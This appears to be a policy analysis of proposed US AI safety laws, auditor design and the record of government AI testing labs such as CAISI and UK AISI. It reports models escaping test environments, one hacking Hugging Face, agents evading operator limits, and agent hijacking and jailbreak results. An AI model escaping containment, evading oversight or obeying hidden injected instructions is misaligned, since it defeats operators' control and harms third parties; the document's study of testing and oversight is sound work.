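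The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

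The signatories set no dates in September, but in December they agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened the board committee.

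The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask the six companies on 1 January which auditors they hired. But the auditors will begin work up to a month before the companies have to set standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date in the accord and still release several models before its first audit was complete.

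The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside their test environments. All three companies disclosed them, which suggests that developers will share some bad news without an audit law. The incidents also show that the companies' own controls failed.

### Tests before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require Energy Department testing for developers whose systems cross a threshold of computing power, Biometric Update reports. The bill sets that threshold at 10^26 calculations during training. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

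However, the bill sets no passing score, so the hypothetical developer could release its model on 1 March despite the three break-ins, as long as it had cooperated. The department would send the developer a report, and the results would help Congress decide on permanent rules. Required testing would not give the testers their extra month, but it would produce much better information than voluntary testing because the least cooperative developers would have to take part.

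A wide-ranging 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn also contains an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an "obligation to participate". Blackburn cosponsored the TEST AI Act, which provides for voluntary testbeds, so she apparently sees voluntary and required testing as compatible.

The SAFE AI Act would give the testers more power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and then a discussion draft. Beyer had helped open MITRE's laboratory two years earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the invented case, the Secretary could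 hold the model back until the testers had finished.

The provision on internal deployment matters because a developer's staff may use a model for months before customers get it. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so a test in the week before public release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would let the federal center require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond testing. The center would need evidence that a given rate of progress was dangerous, which is harder to get than a finished model's test score.

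Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the President signed the bill in January 2027, the regular tests would begin in about July 2028.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that private verification organizations would do the testing under the act's licensing system. A developer whose model failed would presumably not get approval. A 2023 framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office had already proposed that companies register with an oversight body and test their models before deployment as a condition of a license.

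Schiff argued for outside monitors in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said a law must require every company to have them. The SAFE draft would use government employees as monitors, which should make the monitors less dependent on the companies' goodwill. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may adopt the developer's views even if the government pays them, so the government would do well to rotate them.

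A slow regulator would also have different effects under the two bills. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a developer has to wait for government approval. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary seems to have to step in to stop a model that the evaluators haven't rejected. An understaffed office would therefore delay harmless models under MONITOR and might let dangerous ones through under SAFE.

### What a gate needs

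The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the staffing problem in reviewing another proposal for a release gate. It argues that the gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the center would have to keep pace with every major release. It also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

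Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and the center can test 24. At the end of the year, six of the 30 models would still be waiting, and the next one submitted would wait three months. Even with the $27 million requested for 2027, the center's target is eight published evaluation reports. It could do more tests than it publishes, but it would probably need much more money to run required tests before models are released.

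Accuracy matters as much as speed. Suppose two of the 30 models are dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 2.8 harmless ones, so about three in five flagged models will be harmless. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban. The testers in the invented example are also right to ask for another month, because they would learn far more from 80 more simulated networks than from arguing over the first 20.

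The gate will also miss an average of one dangerous model every five years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed model could do. It might be acceptable if the model helps criminals steal passwords and companies can repair the damage. If the model could help somebody start a pandemic, the risk would be unacceptable and the government would need protections beyond the test.

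### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act draft

The draft from Obernolte and Trahan would leave most of the checking to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the federal center. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each would also have to hire a licensed auditor and give it sufficient access to company materials. The auditor would report to the center, and state attorneys general could request the reports.

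The auditor would examine whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. Suppose the invented developer had promised to delay any model that breaks into more than 10 percent of the simulated networks. The model broke into 15 percent, so releasing it on 1 March would break the promise. The auditor could refer the case to the federal Attorney General, who could ask a court for a fine or an order to stop. If the developer had set its limit at 25 percent, it would have kept its promise, and the auditor would have to argue that the limit was too high, which is much harder because nobody has agreed on an acceptable number.

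Going to court also takes time. The developer would only have to publish its risk assessment by the day of release, so the model might be in use for weeks before a judge heard the case. If the model's weights were open, anyone could have copied them by then.

The maximum fine is $1 million a day, according to Trahan's office, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as $1 million per violation. A daily fine would total $365 million over a year, which is 73 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer the rules cover but less than 1 percent for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. A court order would be a greater threat to the largest companies than the fine.

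The center could revoke an auditor's license if the auditor seriously failed to remain independent or used obsolete methods. Its staff would have to keep testing models themselves to recognize obsolete methods. They could also repeat some of the audits. If an auditor overlooks serious problems in three of 12 audits and the center repeats two at random, it has a 45 percent chance of catching at least one bad audit. Repeating four raises the chance to 75 percent. Private auditing would therefore reduce the center's testing but not replace it.

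The draft would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, because one missed fault could bankrupt them. But a hospital that lost its patient records to a badly audited model could not sue the auditor, whose main risk would be losing its license. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, has called for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. The draft's immunity works against that goal, but Congress could limit it to auditors who followed the center's methods.

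### Whether the FRONTIER Act keeps the auditors

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organizations. The original version, H.R. 9925, took its auditing system from the Great American AI Act draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including independent audits and incident reports, that vary with the developer's size.

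H.R. 9925 added a government power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The earlier draft's summary doesn't mention this power. The revised version also lets the government block dangerous models. However, it sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to stop the hypothetical model could not cite a federal limit on network break-ins.

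The July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while the revised bill would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte led the original but had not signed on to the revised bill by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under the accord and the Great American AI Act draft, each developer hires its own auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers instead pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit. The fees would fund the auditors, and developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

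Suppose an auditor earns $4 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report in the first year puts $16 million of future income at risk. If a clearinghouse instead collects $4 million from each of five developers and pays for the audits from the common fund, the same report costs the auditor nothing, and might earn it more work if the clearinghouse rewards careful firms.

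Some evidence for this design comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The repeat measurements may explain part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring what a model might do if misused, so AI auditors have more room for honest disagreement.

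The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that developers could choose whether to join. In the example, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income if a developer left after a bad report, so it would face the pressure to be lenient instead of the auditor. A mandatory fee would remove most of that pressure, and the Great American AI Act draft would already let the federal center charge the largest developers.

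The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is one reason it prefers accredited private auditors to direct government testing. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure when deciding which firms to accredit. Assigning auditors by lottery would at least stop officials from using the choice of auditor to favor or punish a company.

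The clearinghouse would change who chooses the auditor for the release decision and how the developer's money reaches that auditor. It would not by itself give anyone the power to stop the release on 1 March, but Congress could combine it with any of the bills that would.

### The arguments of companies and safety groups

Industry's main objection to outside audits is the risk of leaks. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the Great American AI Act draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk, the Washington Examiner reported. The concern is reasonable, since any outsider with access to an unreleased model could steal it or lose a password. But it is a reason to test in secure rooms on the developer's premises, as the SAFE draft's embedded evaluators could do, rather than to forgo outside examination.

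Not all the companies oppose legislation. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Supporters of private verification, such as Freedman, argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could adapt more quickly than a government office. But competition improves audits only if buyers want strict ones, and a developer hiring its own auditor may prefer a quick, cheap audit.

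Safety advocates agree that outside testing is needed but disagree on what to concede to get it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would block so many state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A Senate draft that Reuters described in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three newest House and Senate proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which meets the objection to preemption but gives companies less reason to support the proposals.

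In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself." Maloy, a Utah Republican, said more mildly that developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. A required test with no government veto would satisfy Maloy's standard, while Jacobs also wants penalties and emergency powers.

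The best argument for a legal duty is that one uncooperative developer can cause a disaster even if the other five behave well. The strongest objection to a government veto is that current tests are too crude to support one, as the example of the flagged models suggests. Congress could reasonably require the tests now and reserve the veto for the few dangers that testers can measure well or whose harm nobody could undo. This would be stricter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and looser than MONITOR.

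Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act 31 days before this Congress ends. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, but a new bill would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. So far, Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of the three newest proposals.

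## What public testing facilities have delivered

Every proposal for tests or audits, voluntary or required, depends at least partly on how well a public laboratory does its work. A laboratory's outputs are its reports, tests and guides. Its outcomes are what other people do because of them, such as fixing a flaw or buying a different product. For example, an excellent federal report on systems that sort disability benefit claims would be an output, and it would lead to an outcome only if the agency changed its contract or the vendor changed its software.

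The federal AI testing center has published enough for outsiders to judge the quality of its outputs. There is much less evidence about outcomes, and the best of it comes from the companies the center tests.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones the center had built with universities and other agencies.

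The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average.

The gap was wider on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

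NIST's announcement gives the hijacking ratio without the underlying rates, so the ratio is hard to interpret. A twelvefold difference would be alarming if the lower rate were 5 percent, but not if it were 0.1 percent. The jailbreak figures are clearer, though they matter mainly to a company that runs the model as published and wants to keep its customers from misusing it. Criminals can download the weights and train the model not to refuse, as they can with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

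CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This test shares some of the problem with Senator Schmitt's "content bias", because someone has to decide which answers are misleading.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick immediately cited the results as showing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the first claim for the models compared, but they don't establish the second, because the center had tested models from only one foreign company.

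### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 the center tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model trailed the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

The center combined many benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In the center's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

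The center then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The single number conceals a wide spread. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with the gap in percentage points.

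| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
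| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |

The average gap is 35 points on the first three benchmarks and 4 points on the other six. Leaked questions may have raised V4's scores on public benchmarks, while PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so their answers were unlikely to be in V4's training data. V4 did badly on the cybersecurity benchmark even though it is public, so the three tests probably also require skills that V4 lacks. The cybersecurity result is less certain because the center estimated it from only some of the tasks.

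The center chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look weak, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders can't rerun PortBench. The center also gave its five subjects equal weight, and other weights would produce a different gap. For example, a laboratory that mainly wants help with chemistry would notice a gap much smaller than eight months.

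The center's conclusion on cost was nearly the opposite of the one in its September report. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison somewhat overstates V4's advantage because it counts only tasks that both models solved and leaves out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Still, the center published a finding that favored a Chinese model while the administration wanted American AI to dominate, which is some evidence that the center was independent at the time.

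### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) published its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model's release. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai released the next version 28 days after the report.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that testing a model only with openly malicious requests can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. The center gave GLM-5.2 30 such requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

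GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of 31 public attacks worked on it. It also resisted attacks tailored by an automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. That second test covered only one kind of attack. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat DeepSeek's weaknesses as typical of Chinese AI.

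The biology test is the hardest to interpret. The center measured how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confidently wrong answer counted against a model as much as a dangerous one. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models. The center also ran GLM-5.2 on the center's own servers, so customers of Z.ai's online service might encounter different safeguards.

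For the capability tests, the center used versions of three American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with their outer safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so their use shows that voluntary cooperation had given the center some of the access it needs.

In July the center and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due, early enough to warn network defenders. One test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

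Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers had deliberately included. The test therefore shows a danger to small, badly defended networks, as the two institutes say.

The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 24 percent on a benchmark for building attacks. The center's own report from earlier that month gave it 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, but it is nearly three times the stated margin. The margin probably leaves out some of the variation between teams' setups.

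Britain's UK AISI provided a better check by testing GLM-5.2 separately. It found the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the same match the American center had picked. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was level only with the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI put the overall gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in early and mid-2025. The two laboratories reached similar results with partly different tests, which is good evidence that they were measuring real capabilities.

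### Who used the results

Apart from Lutnick, the clearest users of CAISI's evaluations are people who want to know how fast Chinese AI is catching up. The evaluations measure this fairly well. CAISI had already tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, so officials could follow the gap over time.

No federal agency is known to have chosen or dropped a model because of one of these reports. The center's agreement with the General Services Administration could change that, but most of the published evaluations cover Chinese open-weight models, which agencies already had other reasons to avoid.

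Download counts would be one way to look for the September 2025 report's effect on private users. According to the report, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January, but that rise came before publication, so it can't show the report's influence. A later fall wouldn't prove much either, because people move on to newer models anyway.

The evidence that testing led to repairs is better. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hijacking attack could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

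OpenAI also said Britain's institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a jailbreak serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards.

Lawmakers who cite safety and security hoped for these outcomes, but the evidence for them comes from the companies' own accounts, and a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it didn't fix. It's also unclear how many of the flaws the companies' own testers would have found a few weeks later. The center could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing, after a delay, how many serious flaws it reported, how many the developer already knew about, and how many remained when it tested again.

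NIST has outlined a way to evaluate AI standards that would also suit the center's own work. GovCIO describes it as a "theory of change", which means writing down each step that is supposed to lead from an activity to its goal and then checking the steps. For a security flaw, there are few steps. A tester finds the flaw, the developer fixes it, and the tester tries again. For a public comparison of models, somebody has to read the report, trust it, choose differently because of it, and then have fewer failures. The center has published evidence for at most the first of these steps.

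### The center in late 2026

In April 2026 the center got a new director, who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. The center still had no permanent director on 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story about it, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs. Other staff had also left. By early December there was no sign of a permanent appointment.

The halt in publishing that the Associated Press reported had already led members of Congress to ask questions in August.

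The timing is a little puzzling. The center had published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, so the gap was less than six weeks even at the end of August. Before releasing the DeepSeek V4 results in May, it seems to have published no evaluations for about five months. The members may therefore have known about particular reports that the center was holding back.

The halt was also less complete than the Associated Press's wording suggests. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released on 14 August, between the July evaluation of Kimi K3 and guidance from October. The list appears to be in date order, which would mean the center published something about a new model after mid-August. The list includes no later evaluation.

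The center has continued to issue guidance, joining the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in October to recommend ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's limits. The guidance was a prompt response to that summer's escapes from test environments.

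The practices range from designing technical controls to verifying containment before restarting an agent. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly, though the center was itself under criticism for not sharing its own information. NIST's draft guide on measuring uplift followed in late November, so the center was still doing technical work after the Associated Press story. A buyer cannot learn from either document how any particular model performed.

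### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to a White House office, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. It is unclear how the center's work would fit with either.

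Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The concern is strongest for bad results about American companies, since the President has praised several of them and signed an accord with them. The center can choose what to publish, and still could under H.R. 9363, so outsiders could not tell a suppressed report from a test that never took place.

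The center has never had a court's independence, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves the President. Secretary Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek show how readily a secretary will interpret its results. But an order through the department usually leaves some record that Congress can ask for, whereas an informal request to soften a finding may not.

Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because senior officials can easily ignore a small office inside a measurement agency when they decide how to respond to a dangerous model, and a finding that reaches the White House early may do more good than one posted on a website.

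There is less reason to expect the arrangement to bring in money. The President requested an increase to $27 million months before the reports of informal contact with the White House, so the request isn't evidence that the contact helps.

Both sides could be right, because the center might gain influence inside the government while outsiders come to trust it less. The most informative evidence would be a published evaluation that is unfavorable to a leading American developer, which would address the critics' concerns better than any assurance from the White House.

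### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that had started with £100 million. Its job was to test the most powerful models, study how to make them safer and advise the government. Like the American center, it depends largely on developers' cooperation. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

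The institute has several times the American center's budget and produces a broader range of work. Besides evaluating models, it analyzes trends across many of them, including the narrowing gap between open and closed models. It also built Inspect, free software for running AI tests. The American center used Inspect to test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, so software that British taxpayers funded has saved American taxpayers money. This is an example of the public-good argument, and unlike most claims about testing facilities, outsiders can verify it from the center's descriptions of its methods.

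The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described are the best evidence that the institute has improved safety. They show that it found weaknesses in widely used products, but not how much harm the fixes prevented. No published evaluation seems to show that its work has led British companies or agencies to adopt more AI or choose better systems.

### The European Union's testing facilities

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities were meant to help companies, especially small ones, try out AI products that are nearly ready to sell. Four networks of laboratories and test sites opened in January 2023, one each for farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. The EU and national governments share the cost of more than €220 million over five years.

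A company with a weeding robot, for example, can pay to run it on a test farm to find out whether it pulls up crops as well as weeds. The customer chooses which product to test and what questions the test should answer. This kind of testing is closer to the sector testbeds in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and to MITRE's work for agencies, than to the American center's evaluations of frontier models.

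Companies don't usually pay for useless tests, so paying customers are modest evidence that the facilities are valuable. The evidence is weaker when subsidies cover much of the price. Customer numbers also measure how much the facilities are used rather than their effects, and there seems to be no published evaluation showing whether they have made products safer or brought more of them into use. Companies that seek out tests may be better run than others, so their later success isn't necessarily due to the facility.

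A lottery could separate the two effects. Suppose 200 companies apply for 100 places and the facility draws the winners at random. Two years later, 60 of the winners and 50 of the losers have a product in use. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 14, so the facility would need several hundred more applicants before it could claim an effect of that size. It would also have to record how often the products fail once people use them, since good tests should keep some products off the market.
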